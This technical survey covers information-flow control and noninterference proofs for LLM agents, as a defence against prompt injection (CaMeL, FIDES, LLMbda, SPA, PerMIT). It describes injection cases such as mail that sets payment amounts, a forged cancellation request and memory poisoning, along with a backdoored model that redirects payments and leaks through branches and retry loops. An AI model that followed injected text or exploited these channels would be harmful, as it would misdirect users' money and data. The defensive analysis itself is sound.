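To keep the mail from influencing the tool call, the attention mask has to block indirect routes as well as the direct one. Suppose the prompt contains the mail followed by the request, and the model then writes the tool call. If the mask only stops the tool call's positions from attending to the mail, the request's positions can still attend to it in the first layer. In the second layer, the tool call's positions can attend to the request's positions, which now carry information about the mail.

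Let $A(i)$ be the set of positions that position $i$ may attend to, including itself. Let $C$ be a set of trusted positions that is closed, meaning that if $i$ is in $C$, then so is every position in $A(i)$. Suppose two prompts have the same tokens at every position in $C$ but contain different mail. We can prove that every position in $C$ has the same vector in both runs, at every layer.

The proof is by induction over the layers. Before the first layer, a vector depends only on its token and its position number, which are the same in both runs. Now suppose that the vectors in $C$ agree after layer $\ell$. The next layer computes

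$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = F_\ell\big(h_i^{(\ell)},\ \{h_j^{(\ell)} : j \in A(i)\}\big)$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for everything the layer does. If $i$ is in $C$, all the vectors on the right belong to positions in $C$, so they agree by assumption. The function is the same in both runs, so the results agree too.

The model therefore gives the next token the same probabilities in both runs if it computes them from a position in $C$. Suppose the new token may attend only to itself and to positions in $C$. Adding it to $C$ gives another closed set, so the same argument applies to the next token, and so on to the end of the tool call. The whole tool call therefore has the same distribution whatever the mail contains, so δ = 0. The proof doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it holds even for a model that would follow any stranger's instructions if it could read them.

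This holds only if the mail cannot affect the trusted tokens in any other way. The mask must depend only on the labels, not on the text. The harness must also number the trusted tokens independently of the mail, because otherwise the mail's length could change their position numbers and affect the payment. In some models, tokens also compete for limited places in parts of a layer, so the mail could affect a trusted position without any attention between them.

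Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, gives a similar proof for a system that cryptographically signs each token's trust level and applies a hard mask to an existing model. But the mask in the paper's formulas is reversed. It blocks each position from attending to anything more trusted than itself, so tokens in the mail can't attend to the request, while tokens in the request can attend to any mail that comes before them. This protects the confidentiality of trusted text, but the theorem is about integrity, which requires blocking attention to less trusted text.

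Reversing the inequality would fix the mask, but the theorem still wouldn't cover a reply that draws on the attacker's text. In Gupta's design, a generated token takes the lowest trust level among the tokens that led to it, so a reply that draws on a web page gets the web page's trust level. The theorem protects only positions that are more trusted than the attacker's text. Gupta reports that none of 346 attack prompts succeeded, compared with about half against the unprotected model, but the theorem can't explain this result.

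A correct mask severely limits what the assistant can do, because the model chooses its action as if the mail weren't there. This is acceptable in the plumber example, since the user states the amount and the address book contains the account. But the assistant can't carry out "Pay the invoice in Bob's latest email", because the amount is in the mail. It also can't follow "Phone me if anything looks urgent", because the decision to phone would depend on what strangers wrote.

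A model whose control positions can't attend to untrusted text can still be useful, at least as an assistant to a trusted user, though Pant and colleagues conclude that it would be useless. If the user asks for a summary of their mail, other positions can write it. These positions may read both the request and the mail, since trusted information may flow to untrusted places, but no position that chooses an action may then read the summary. A harness can get the same separation from an unmodified model by making two calls and leaving the mail out of the one that chooses actions.

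### Separate modules for separate data

The proof for masks also assumes that the weights are the same in both runs. This assumption fails if the mail was part of the training data. A provider that trains on users' mail lets strangers influence the weights, and a mask over the prompt does not prevent this.

*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) addresses the corresponding problem for secrets. Its example is a company that wants to train a coding assistant on all its code, although each employee may see only some of it. Noninterference here means that if two sets of training data agree on everything a user may see, the models trained on them must give that user the same distribution over outputs for every query.

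The design trains a separate module, or expert, on each restricted collection of data. For each query, a gating function picks the most relevant experts from those the user may access, and the system combines their outputs or their weights. Data the user may not see has affected only experts that don't run, so it can't affect the answer as long as the gating function hasn't learned from it either. If the gating function had learned from all the data, its choice of experts could reveal something about the restricted collections.

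Tiwari and colleagues need only 20 experts for 20 collections, while training one model for each combination of permissions would require up to about a million models. In tests with GPT-2 and OPT, two older language models, their design added at most 1.9% to the running time when the experts ran in parallel. It also improved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by 38% to 62% compared with training on public data alone.

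This guarantee covers training data but not the prompt, because every expert that runs also processes any email in the prompt. The same design also protects integrity if the labels mark trust instead of secrecy. A provider could train one expert on strangers' emails and leave it out of any call that chooses a payment, while a mask prevents the email in the prompt from influencing that choice.

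## Can the guarantee hold if the model is treated as unknown code?

A harness can keep the mail from affecting the tool call by leaving the mail out of the prompt. Unlike a mask inside the model, this doesn't require access to the model's weights. The general rule is that every model output carries the join of the labels of everything in its prompt.

With this rule, a proof needs almost no facts about the model, so it holds even for a model that follows instructions from anyone. The proof compares two runs that differ only in the mail, for an observer who sees only trusted values. If the observer can see the output of any given call to the model, every part of the prompt was trusted too, because the join is at least as high as the label of each part. Both runs therefore sent the same prompt, and the reply has the same distribution in both. If the observer can't see the output, the reply doesn't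 matter.

This covers a single call. A real harness makes many calls, branches on the replies and often runs code the model wrote, so the labels have to follow the data through all of these steps.

### Two models, one of which reads the mail

In a simple agent, the rule soon blocks everything, because once the conversation contains one stranger's message, every later output is untrusted. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern to avoid this. A privileged model reads the user's request and may call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text instead. The harness stores the quarantined model's answers in variables and gives the privileged model only the variables' names.

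Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of a user who wants a summary of three emails sent to somebody on Slack. The privileged model orders these calls:

```
read_emails(number=3)
query_llm(prompt="Summarize ...", input=#read_emails_0)
send_message(to=user, message=#query_llm_0)
```

The name `#read_emails_0` stands for the emails, and the harness replaces it with their contents just before running the call. An injected instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but it can't change the recipient, because the model that chose the recipient never read the emails.

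The pattern doesn't protect the arguments of a tool call. For example, the privileged model's plan might use the quarantined model to extract a plumber's fee from the mail, then pass that amount to the payment tool. A stranger could set the amount by sending an email, even though the privileged model has read no mail. A plan can even use the quarantined model's output to select the next tool. A planner tested by Garby and colleagues wrote a loop that did this when the user told it to follow the instructions in a file.

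*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which combines the pattern with labels. The privileged model writes a program in a form of Python before any untrusted data could reach it. An interpreter runs the program and records, for each value, which sources influenced it and who may read it. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy, such as "the amount must not come from the mail".

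CaMeL came without a proof. Its creators called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work, and this was one of the main reasons Garby and colleagues developed the LLMbda calculus. (They also found flaws in CaMeL's tracking, which the next section covers.)

### Conversations that carry labels

The LLMbda calculus can express both a harness and the code that a model writes for the harness to run. Every value has a label, and so does the current conversation, which is the list of messages that the model reads before its next reply. Four operations act on the conversation:

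- `send` adds a value to the conversation. The conversation's new label is the join of its old label and every label inside the value, including those in nested fields.
- `receive` samples a reply from the model, adds it to the conversation and runs it as code.
- `fork` runs a piece of code that may change the conversation, keeps the result and then restores the conversation.
- `clear` replaces the conversation with an empty one, whose label is the current program-counter label.

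The rule for `receive` does most of the work. Write $c$ for the messages so far and $\ell_c$ for their label. Leaving out the probabilities and the changes to the conversation, the rule is

$$\frac{pc \sqsubseteq \ell_c \qquad r \text{ is a possible reply to } c \qquad \ell_c \vdash \mathrm{parse}(r) \Downarrow V}{pc \vdash \texttt{receive} \Downarrow V}$$

where ⇓ means "evaluates to". The reply runs with the conversation's label as its program-counter label. Every value that a piece of code computes has a label at least as restricted as the program-counter label it ran under, a fact that Garby and colleagues call confinement. If the reply is just the number 120, that number gets the conversation's label. If it is a long program, so does everything the program computes.

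The condition $pc \sqsubseteq \ell_c$ also applies to `send` and `clear`. It prevents a leak like the one in the bank-balance example:

```
send "Remember this: x = false"
if secret: send "Set x = true"
send "What is x?"
answer = receive()
```

Without the condition, the conversation would become secret only if the second line sent its message. When the secret is false, the conversation would stay public, and the public answer "false" would reveal the secret. With the condition, the interpreter stops the program at the second line when the secret is true, because a secret decision may not affect a public conversation. An observer can still learn something from seeing the program stop, but termination-insensitive guarantees allow this leak.

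A tool can check its inputs with `assert`, which stops the program unless a value's label may flow to a given label. A payment tool can use it to reject any payee or amount that carries U. A program can also test, without stopping, whether a value may flow to some label ℓ. The result carries ℓ, not the label of the value.

This is safe even though a label can depend on secrets. Suppose an observer can see the answer, which means that ℓ is visible to them. If they can also see the value, it has the same label in both runs, so the test gives the same answer. If they can't, the value's label isn't allowed to flow to ℓ in either run, so the answer is no both times.

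### The plumber's payment, label by label

Here is how these rules apply to our running example. The harness sends the user's request and a description of the tools, and the model replies with this plan:

```
mail = read_mail()
summary = quarantine("Summarise this: " + mail)
payee = look_up("plumber")
pay(payee, 120)
show(summary)
```

The function `quarantine` forks the conversation, clears the copy, sends its text and returns the reply. The payment tool accepts values labelled S but not values that carry U.

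| Step | Program-counter label | What happens to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| The harness sends the request | none | The main conversation becomes S |
| The harness receives the plan | none | The plan's code will run under S |
| `read_mail()` | S | The mail is S, U |
| `fork` and `clear` | S | The new, empty conversation is S |
| `send` the mail | S | The new conversation becomes S, U |
| `receive` the summary | S, U while the reply runs | The summary is S, U |
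| The fork ends | S | The main conversation returns and is still S |
| `look_up("plumber")` | S | The payee is S |
| `pay(payee, 120)` | S | Both arguments are S, so the check passes |
| `show(summary)` | S | The user may see a value labelled S, U |

The number 120 is a constant, but it carries S because the code that contains it runs under S.

If the harness had put the mail into the main conversation, that conversation would have become S, U. All the model's later tool calls would have run under S, U, so the payment tool would have refused the payment even if the model had ignored the stranger and ordered the right one.

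Now suppose the plan contains this line:

```
if "urgent" in summary: pay(payee, 1200)
```

The condition depends on the summary, so the call runs under S, U. Both arguments, including the payee from the address book, then carry U, and the check fails. The tool doesn't need a separate check on who decided to call it, because confinement records that in the arguments' labels.

A stranger might also persuade the quarantined model to reply with code that calls `pay`. That code would run under S, U, so its payment would fail too. The proof therefore doesn't depend on keeping tools away from the quarantined model. However, the failed check stops the whole program before the real payment, so the plumber goes unpaid. The user would be better off with a plan that pays before summarising.

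### The theorem

The model samples its replies, so a program that calls it has a probability distribution over results. Garby and colleagues give the example of a program that asks a model twice to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3, and then counts the heads. If the model follows the instruction exactly, the count is 0 with probability 0.49, 1 with probability 0.42 and 2 with probability 0.09. As before, a program's probabilities add up to less than 1 if some runs hang or stop at a failed check.

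Fix an observer who sees values up to some label *m*. Write $(C_0, e_0) \sim_m (C_1, e_1)$ when two starting conversations and programs differ only in parts that this observer can't see. Write $[\![C, e]\!]_m$ for the distribution over what the observer sees at the end. The theorem states that, for every *m*,

$$(C_0, e_0) \sim_m (C_1, e_1) \;\Longrightarrow\; [\![C_0, e_0]\!]_m \smile [\![C_1, e_1]\!]_m$$

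The symbol ⌣ means that the two distributions are compatible, so some distribution ω, with total probability at most 1, gives every outcome at least as high a probability as each of them does. Garby and colleagues call this property termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. They prove it for every program in the calculus, apart from those that use endorsement to make explicit exceptions.

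In the plumber example, *m* is S, so the observer sees all trusted values, secret or not. The two starting points have the same request and address book but different mail. The theorem applies to the payment if we treat the program as ending when the payment tool checks its arguments, with the payee and amount as its result. Their labels may rise after the check, for example when the program adds the payment to a larger record that also contains the mail, but by then the payee and amount are fixed.

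Suppose the model plans the correct payment 97% of the time and misreads 120 as 210 the other 3%. If no run hangs or stops early, these percentages are the same for every possible mail, because ω has a total of at most 1. If the first distribution already adds up to 1, ω can't be larger than it anywhere, so ω equals it. By the same argument, ω equals the second distribution, so the two distributions are the same.

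If the model is deterministic, the theorem becomes ordinary termination-insensitive noninterference. The probabilistic property also appeared earlier, in Smith and Alpízar's (2011) work on programs that make random choices.

### Proving it by skipping what the observer can't see

The proof defines a second way of running programs, called "skipping semantics", that produces ω directly, because finding a suitable ω separately for every pair of starting points would be hard. Skipping semantics follows the ordinary rules until a label rises above what the observer may see, then abandons that computation and replaces it with an empty value.

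With the plumber's observer, the skipping semantics samples the plan as usual, since the main conversation is visible. It skips the summary because the conversation containing the mail is not visible, and then continues to the payment.

The proof needs three facts about skipping:

- It gives every visible outcome at least as high a probability as the ordinary semantics does. The replies that it skips would have shared a total probability of at most 1 between them, and all of them look the same to the observer. Skipping them can only remove chances to hang or stop.
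- It gives the same distribution for any two starting points that look the same to the observer, because it never uses the parts that differ.
- Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

Write $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ for the two ordinary distributions, and $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ for the skipping ones. The first two facts give

$$\mu_0 \;\le\; \omega_0 \;=\; \omega_1 \;\ge\; \mu_1$$

By the third fact, $\omega_0$ is a valid choice for ω, so $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are compatible.

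Smith and Alpízar used a similar idea, but they cut the restricted parts out of the program's text before running it. That isn't possible for an agent, because some of the code doesn't exist until the model writes it. The restricted parts must instead be skipped during the run, and defining this skipping for the full calculus takes 76 rules.

### How much can hanging reveal?

Compatibility also limits how far apart the two distributions can be. Let $d_0$ and $d_1$ be the probabilities that the two programs fail to finish. Both distributions lie below ω, so the distance between them is at most

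$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu_0(q) - \mu_1(q)| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_q (\omega(q) - \mu_0(q)) + \sum_q (\omega(q) - \mu_1(q))\Big) \;\le\; \frac{d_0 + d_1}{2}$$

The last step holds because ω sums to at most 1, $\mu_0$ sums to $1 - d_0$, and $\mu_1$ sums to $1 - d_1$. If the assistant fails to finish with probability 0.02 after one mail and 0.04 after another, the distance is at most 0.03.

The distance can actually be this large. Suppose the user lets the assistant choose between a card payment and a bank transfer, and it picks each half the time:

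| | Card | Transfer | Doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first mail | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| After the second mail | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The card and transfer columns differ by 0.04 and 0.02, so the distance is half the sum, 0.03. An observer who can tell that a run has failed to finish can also use the last column, which raises the distance to 0.04. By the same calculation, the distance for such an observer never exceeds the larger of the two probabilities of not finishing.

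A failed label check counts as not finishing, so the bound is of little use for an agent whose checks often fail. If 40% of runs stop after either mail, the bound is 0.40.

Distributions can also be compatible even when the stranger's message strongly influences the runs that finish. Suppose the user tells the assistant to add a random tip of 1 to 10 euros. The program picks the tip without reading the mail, but then loops forever unless the tip equals a number in the stranger's message. If the message contains a 3, the program pays a tip of 3 with probability 0.1 and otherwise hangs, and likewise for a 7.

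These distributions are compatible, because the uniform distribution over all ten tips is at least as large as both. The stranger hasn't made any tip more likely. But whenever a payment goes through, the tip is the one the stranger wanted. If somebody restarts the program each time it hangs, the stranger will almost certainly get that tip eventually. The theorem covers a single run of the program, not restarts from outside.

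### What the theorem assumes about the model

The theorem's only assumption about the model is that each reply is sampled from a distribution that depends only on the current conversation. The model doesn't even have to produce valid code.

The theorem also holds whatever function from text to code the harness uses to parse the replies. If a bug in the parser turned "The boiler is leaking" into a command to pay a stranger, the command would still run under the label of the conversation it came from.

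In Myers and colleagues' work on code with gaps, a type checker had to approve the attacker's code before it ran. The LLMbda interpreter accepts any code and restricts it as it runs. Restricting code at runtime suits an agent better, since the harness can't check a plan before the model has written it.

Garby and colleagues checked the theorem's proof in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. They also wrote the interpreter in Lean and proved that it behaves as the theorem assumes. This second proof uses a table that lists in advance the model's reply at each call, after every possible conversation. Once the table is fixed, the interpreter is a deterministic function. If we fill in the table at random, using the model's own probabilities, the interpreter's results have exactly the distribution that appears in the theorem.

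This connects the theorem to the program people run, which a proof on paper usually doesn't do. The connection ends at the network call to the model, where the proof assumes each reply is a fresh sample from the right distribution.

### What other designs prove

FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, uses the same basic rule of giving each model reply the join of the labels of the conversation and the tool descriptions. It keeps a tool result in a variable only if showing it to the model would raise the conversation's label, so the model can still read trusted results directly. FIDES has one fixed loop, in which the model chooses an action, the harness checks it against a policy and runs it, and the model receives the result.

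Garby and colleagues credit FIDES with noninterference for integrity. This holds for the simplest version of the loop, which uses no variables and allows important actions only if their labels are trusted. Until the first untrusted result arrives, two runs with the same trusted data have the same conversation, so the model's next output has the same distribution in both. After that, everything the model produces is untrusted, and the harness blocks all important actions. A stranger also can't prevent an important action by making the agent hang, since all such actions happen before the agent reads anything untrusted.

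For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues guarantee a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Take the sequence of steps that the agent followed in a run, and treat it as a single function *g* on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any two stores $d_1$ and $d_2$ with the same public data,

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Longrightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

where $=_L$ means "has the same public data as". This rules out copying a secret into a public place. But it applies the same *g* to both stores, so it ignores what an observer can learn from which steps the agent chose. Consider this program:

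```
for each digit d of the PIN:
    for n = 0 to 9:
        if d == n: post(n)
```

The program posts the whole PIN in public. But any single run posts a fixed series of numbers, and those steps would have the same effect whatever the PIN was, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy. Explicit secrecy alone doesn't block the leak, though a strict policy on the `post` tool might.

Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because they consider noninterference too restrictive, since it would essentially forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading a secret. That is a fair description of a loop in which the model sees each result before choosing the next step, but not of a plan that the model wrote from public data alone. Such a plan can read a secret and then post a fixed public message, because its program-counter label is still public. Garby and colleagues object that explicit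 secrecy is weakest where data can easily turn into control, as in an agent that runs generated code.

The proof for FIDES also assumes a deterministic model, and it covers only this one loop. An earlier proof by Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, is also limited to a single design. In their system, an isolated planner works from trusted data, while other components handle untrusted data. Garby and colleagues describe the result as a form of noninterference for a fixed architecture. Costa and colleagues object that the working version lets untrusted data affect plans through implicit flows, so the proof doesn't fully describe the software.

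### Letting a type checker read the model's code

Another approach is to write the harness in an existing language with a strong type system and require the model's code to pass the type checker. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) does this in Haskell with a system called ELBA. Each call to the model specifies the type of program it must return. The program runs only if it type-checks. Otherwise, the model gets the error message and tries again.

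In their main example, an assistant compiles bibliographies that may contain only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Entries have an abstract type, and only the function that fetches them from DBLP can create values of that type. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only values of that type, so the model's code can sort and filter entries but can't invent one. It also can't use Haskell's ordinary file-writing function, because a Haskell program's type also shows which kinds of outside effects it may have.

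They prove that any property the language guarantees for all well-typed programs still holds when those programs call a model. The proof replaces each model call with an ordinary function that gets code from an arbitrary oracle, type-checks it and runs it if it passes. The result is an ordinary program in the same language, so the language's existing theorem applies to it. Generated code may call the model again, so the system limits how deeply these calls can nest, and the proof uses induction on that depth.

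How much this guarantees depends on what the types express. Suppose the payment tool accepts only payees of an abstract type whose values come from the address book. A stranger then can't introduce a new account, but a model that has read the stranger's mail can still choose the wrong payee or change the amount to 1,200 euros.

To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues reuse LIO, a Haskell library for information-flow control. LIO keeps a current label that rises whenever the program reads restricted data, and a payment tool can be written not to run once that label is untrusted. A program can also run a subtask separately and get back a sealed result, without raising its own label. If the subtask calls a model, this gives the dual-model pattern. Unlike in Willison's version, the model that reads the mail may keep its tools, because LIO blocks calls its label doesn't permit.

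Zhou and colleagues treat the language model as a fixed function and leave out its randomness. For properties that depend on this assumption, they suggest storing each reply and reusing it whenever the same prompt recurs.

If the model's reply to every possible prompt is chosen in advance and stored, a deterministic theorem implies the probabilistic one. For each set of stored replies, termination-insensitive noninterference guarantees that the two runs agree if both finish. Let ω be the distribution of the first run's result, or of the second run's result if only the second one finishes. Then ω gives every outcome at least as high a probability as either run does, and its probabilities sum to at most 1. The two runs' distributions are therefore compatible.

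*Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities* (Odersky and colleagues, 2026) uses Scala's type system instead. A capability is an object that a program must hold to do something, such as use the network. According to Garby and colleagues, the type checker tracks which capabilities a piece of code can reach, so generated code can't pass classified data to a network connection without permission. They add that neither of these typed systems has a machine-checked theorem about the whole agent.

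### Errors that the labels permit

A model can still make mistakes with the data it is allowed to use. If it misreads 120 as 210, the plumber receives 210 euros. Noninterference ensures only that a stranger's message doesn't make this mistake more likely.

A malicious model could do more damage. The confidentiality guarantee still holds, because anything the model produces after reading the address book is secret, and a tool with public effects can refuse it. The integrity guarantee helps less, because a plan made from trusted data counts as trusted. If somebody has trained the model to send every tenth payment to their own account, it will do so whatever the mail contains. A payment tool that accepts only payees from the address book would prevent this, but somebody has to write that rule separately.

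The labels may also allow more than the user would want. Garby and colleagues test agents on a task that involves finding an email from Bob and sending a reminder about a meeting. An injected passage, written as if by Bob, asks for a cancellation instead. An ordinary agent with a single conversation sends the cancellation. An agent that writes its plan first sends the reminder, because the tool accepts only a trusted subject and body.

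But the plan gets the recipient's address by asking a quarantined model to extract it from the email. The address is untrusted, and the tool's policy doesn't check it. An attacker who controls the email could therefore have the reminder sent to a different address without violating the theorem. A stricter policy would block the message unless the agent could find Bob's address in a trusted source.

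The user paying the plumber faces a similar risk from the summary, which is allowed to depend on the mail in any way. The stranger can make it read "The plumber says 120 euros was only a deposit and asks for another 1,080." The assistant will still pay exactly 120 euros to the right account, but the user may believe the summary and order the second payment. The harness would label that order as trusted because it came from the user.

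## Where does the proof stop in a running agent?

The LLMbda theorem covers everything its interpreter tracks. An agent in daily use also depends on code that restarts failed plans, other companies' services, memory that persists between requests, and servers shared by many customers. Information can get around the labels in all of these places. In CaMeL, which has labels but no proof, this can happen even inside the interpreter.

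### A leak through a skipped branch

Recall the bank-balance program:

```
rich = true; tmp = true
if balance > threshold: tmp = false
if tmp: rich = false
```

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter mishandles programs of this kind. It marks `tmp` as secret only if the assignment on the second line runs.

| After line | Balance above the threshold | Balance not above it |
|---|---|---|
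| 1 | `rich` = true, public; `tmp` = true, public | the same |
| 2 | `tmp` = false, secret | skipped, so `tmp` = true, public |
| 3 | skipped, so `rich` = true, public | `rich` = false, public |

Since `rich` stays public either way, the program can use it to choose another threshold and start again. By halving the possible range each time, the program can find any whole-euro balance below about a million in 20 rounds, within a single run.

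The usual fix is a rule that Austin and Flanagan introduced in 2009. LLMbda's condition on `send` applies this rule to conversations. Under program-counter label *pc*, a program may assign to a variable only if *pc* may flow to the label the variable already has. A secret branch therefore can't turn a public variable into a secret one. With this rule, the program stops at the second line if the balance is above the threshold, and otherwise finishes with `rich` = false.

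Suppose two runs reach a secret branch with the same values in their public variables. The rule prevents both runs from writing to public variables inside the branch, so those values still match afterwards.

Stopping still reveals that the balance is large, but a stopped program can't try another threshold, so an observer who sees only the final result learns at most one bit.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) avoids the problem through the design of its planning language. A plan can't assign to a variable twice, and a variable created inside a branch doesn't exist outside it. The checker also reads both sides of every branch before the plan runs.

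Another flaw in CaMeL is that when a program inserts an untrusted value into a string, the resulting string counts as trusted. Giving the string the join of its parts' labels would fix this. CaMeL's labelling rules exist only as Python code, which makes such mistakes hard to find. In LLMbda, a rule like this would have made the noninterference proof fail.

### A retry loop outside the interpreter

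When a CaMeL plan fails, the harness shows the error to the privileged model, which writes another plan. This loop is ordinary code outside the interpreter. Each new plan starts with clean labels, even though the model wrote it after reading an error that may depend on secret or untrusted data. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this. CaMeL censors the error messages, but there is no formal guarantee that the censorship is enough.

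Even an empty error message reveals that a plan failed. Suppose the loop allows ten attempts, shows the model only whether each one failed, and ends at the first success. There are then eleven possible outcomes, from no failures to ten, which can carry about 3.5 bits. If the model can also distinguish two kinds of error, each plan can fail one way when a secret bit is 0 and another way when it is 1, so ten attempts can reveal ten bits.

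A termination-insensitive theorem does not cover what a failed run reveals, and the retry loop passes that information to the next plan. The loop also weakens integrity, because if a stranger's mail makes the first plan fail, it changes the prompt for the second plan, which the harness still treats as trusted. The second plan may also repeat actions that the first already completed, such as paying the plumber.

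Moving the loop inside the interpreter closes the leak. But once a failed plan has read the mail, its error message is untrusted, and so is any plan the model writes after reading that message. The payment tool would reject every later attempt.

Garby and colleagues therefore have the model in their agent, Randori, test and repair its plan in an artificial world, where the tool results contain nothing from the real mail. The agent runs the plan on real data only after this practice has finished. The artificial world doesn't raise information-flow errors, so a plan can succeed there and still fail a label check later.

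SPA asks the model for one complete plan per request and, if the plan fails, ends the request instead of retrying. Zhou and colleagues allow retries only after type errors, which the checker finds before the program runs. If the model wrote the program from trusted data, the error can't contain anything from the mail.

### Labels that are wrong from the start

The theorem compares runs that differ only in restricted inputs. If the harness mistakenly labels the mail as trusted, two runs with different mail have different trusted inputs, so the theorem allows different payments. It still protects the payment from sources correctly labelled as restricted, as long as the mail is the same in both runs.

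One source can also contain text from several people. A bank statement comes from the bank, but the sender of each transfer writes its payment reference. If the harness labels the whole statement as trusted, anyone who sends the user a small amount of money can put text into a trusted prompt. The harness should therefore label the references as untrusted, or label the whole statement as untrusted if it can't separate them.

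*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces the ChatGPT image attack to a mistake of this kind. Instructions from an untrusted document or website entered the app's "Memories" feature, which is supposed to hold the user's own preferences. The instructions then affected all the user's later conversations.

Tools that send data need correct labels too. In another case from the same paper, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains. It mistakenly let one network diagnostic command run without approval, even though the command triggers an address lookup that can carry data to an outside server.

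Girrens and Wang treat the labels and tool policies as trusted parts of their system. They leave it to future work to measure how much damage a wrong policy would do.

### Tools that other people run

LLMbda treats the mailbox, the bank account and every other data source as part of the program, so their contents always carry labels. Garby and colleagues call this a limitation. Real services usually store data without labels.

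If a plan saves the mail summary in a notes app and later reads it back, the note would still be secret and untrusted in LLMbda. A real app returns plain text without labels, and a tool that treats every note as the user's own would label it as trusted. The standard solution is to give the whole app one fixed label. The harness then saves only data that is allowed to flow to that label, and puts the label on everything it reads back.

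Real tools also act while the plan is still running. LLMbda's theorem compares final results, and its simulated tools queue outgoing messages, which become visible when the program ends. A real message can't be recalled if the program then stops, so an observer who sees messages as they go out could learn a secret from where they stop, as with the counting program that prints numbers until it reaches the secret. A harness can prevent this by holding messages back until the plan finishes, but not when the plan needs a reply to continue.

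Some designs also depend on the tools' code being trustworthy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lists this among the assumptions it shares with CaMeL and FIDES. Girrens and Wang instead assume that an attacker may control a tool, including the name and description the model reads while planning.

SPA can hide these descriptions from the planner by having a model describe hypothetical tools for the request, writing the plan for those, and then matching them to installed ones. In tests, about 75% of runs failed at the matching step. Without label checks or attacks, the agent completed 14.1% of tasks this way, compared with 53.0% when the planner had the real descriptions.

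### Memory that lasts until the next request

The theorem covers one run, but an agent with memory can read a stranger's text in one run and use it in a later one. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks about an invoice and says the next day, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the harness stored the invoice without its label, the attacker's account number in it could reach the payment tool as trusted data.

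SPA stores each result with its label and restores the label when a later plan retrieves the result. The planning model sees only the stored value's format, the request that produced it, and a description that the model wrote before any tool ran. It can therefore find yesterday's invoice without reading its contents, and the label check will stop the untrusted account number from reaching the payment tool.

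The planner can still detect whether a stored result exists. SPA saves results only after a request succeeds, so the retry problem recurs across two requests, because a stranger who makes a tool fail during the first can affect the model's input when it plans the second.

Girrens and Wang don't prove noninterference for SPA. They tested it on AgentDojo tasks that they had split into two to five requests. With label checks on, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs, or about two of 949. Those are probably the two runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan. But when they turned off the checks and showed stored values directly to the planner, attacks still succeeded in only 0.6% of runs. The test therefore provides little evidence about delayed attacks, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge.

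*PerMIT* does have a machine-checked theorem about memory. Its protected model can refer to untrusted memories but can't read them until the user, or a model acting as verifier, approves their exact contents. Write DT(ρ) for everything that the approval screen displays in a run ρ, along with the decisions made there, and Beh(ρ) for the protected model's actions and replies. For two runs that differ only in untrusted content,

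$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{DT}(\rho_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_2)$$

The theorem covers interactions of any length. It assumes that labels reflect where data came from, that nobody changes stored entries, and that the screen displays them accurately. It also compares runs with the same random choices and the same schedule. An approval lets a particular tool use an exact value, but it isn't limited to one purpose or time, so an account number approved for one payment can be used in later payments without another check.

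### Agents that send each other messages

Suppose one agent reads the mail and another makes payments, each with its own harness. The mail agent sends the message "Pay the plumber 1,200 euros." If the payment agent's harness treats this message as a request from the user, a stranger who emailed the user can control the payment. Both agents may satisfy noninterference under their own labels, but no single system tracks the data from the mail to the payment.

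One repair is to have the sending harness attach a label that its model can't change and the receiving harness add that label to the conversation. If the receiver can't trust the sender's harness, it has to treat the message as untrusted. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by running the second agent inside the same tracked program, so its results come back with labels.

Correct labels aren't enough if the agents' guarantees are termination-insensitive, because such guarantees can fail even for programs that only run side by side. Agents often also have a supervisor that reports when one of them takes too long. The report turns a hang, which the theorem ignores, into a message that other agents can read.

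*SafeFlow* (2026) tracks untrusted data across messages between agents, but a language model produces some of the evidence for the system's decisions, so those decisions can vary between runs. The remaining steps are deterministic once the evidence is fixed. A proof about those steps wouldn't cover a mistake in the evidence.

Agents may also communicate through channels that nobody labels. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents communicated through shared channels and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

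In their own study, the researchers examined how far labels spread when every message does carry one. They simulated tasks of 20 tool calls without running a language model. Each simulated agent remembered what it received and kept the join of all the labels it had encountered. The researchers then counted the tool calls that involved sensitive data.

With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending every message through a central agent raised this share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct communication, and passing messages around a ring raised it by about 3 points. Direct links between all agents avoided the increase, but 20 agents would need 190 links, and each one has to be monitored. The simulation measures how often labels would restrict an agent's work, not whether secrets leak.

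Agents can also share a memory. In PerMIT's shared version, once enough users' agents approve an entry, it becomes available to everyone without further checks. The guarantee then depends on how often those agents miss an attack. At the error rates the researchers assumed, a poisoned entry has at most a 0.9% chance of being accepted per attempt. The risk is higher if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, as they might when running the same model.

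### Clocks and shared servers

LLMbda's observer sees values but not how long a program takes to compute them. That is a problem if the plan can read a clock:

```
start = now()
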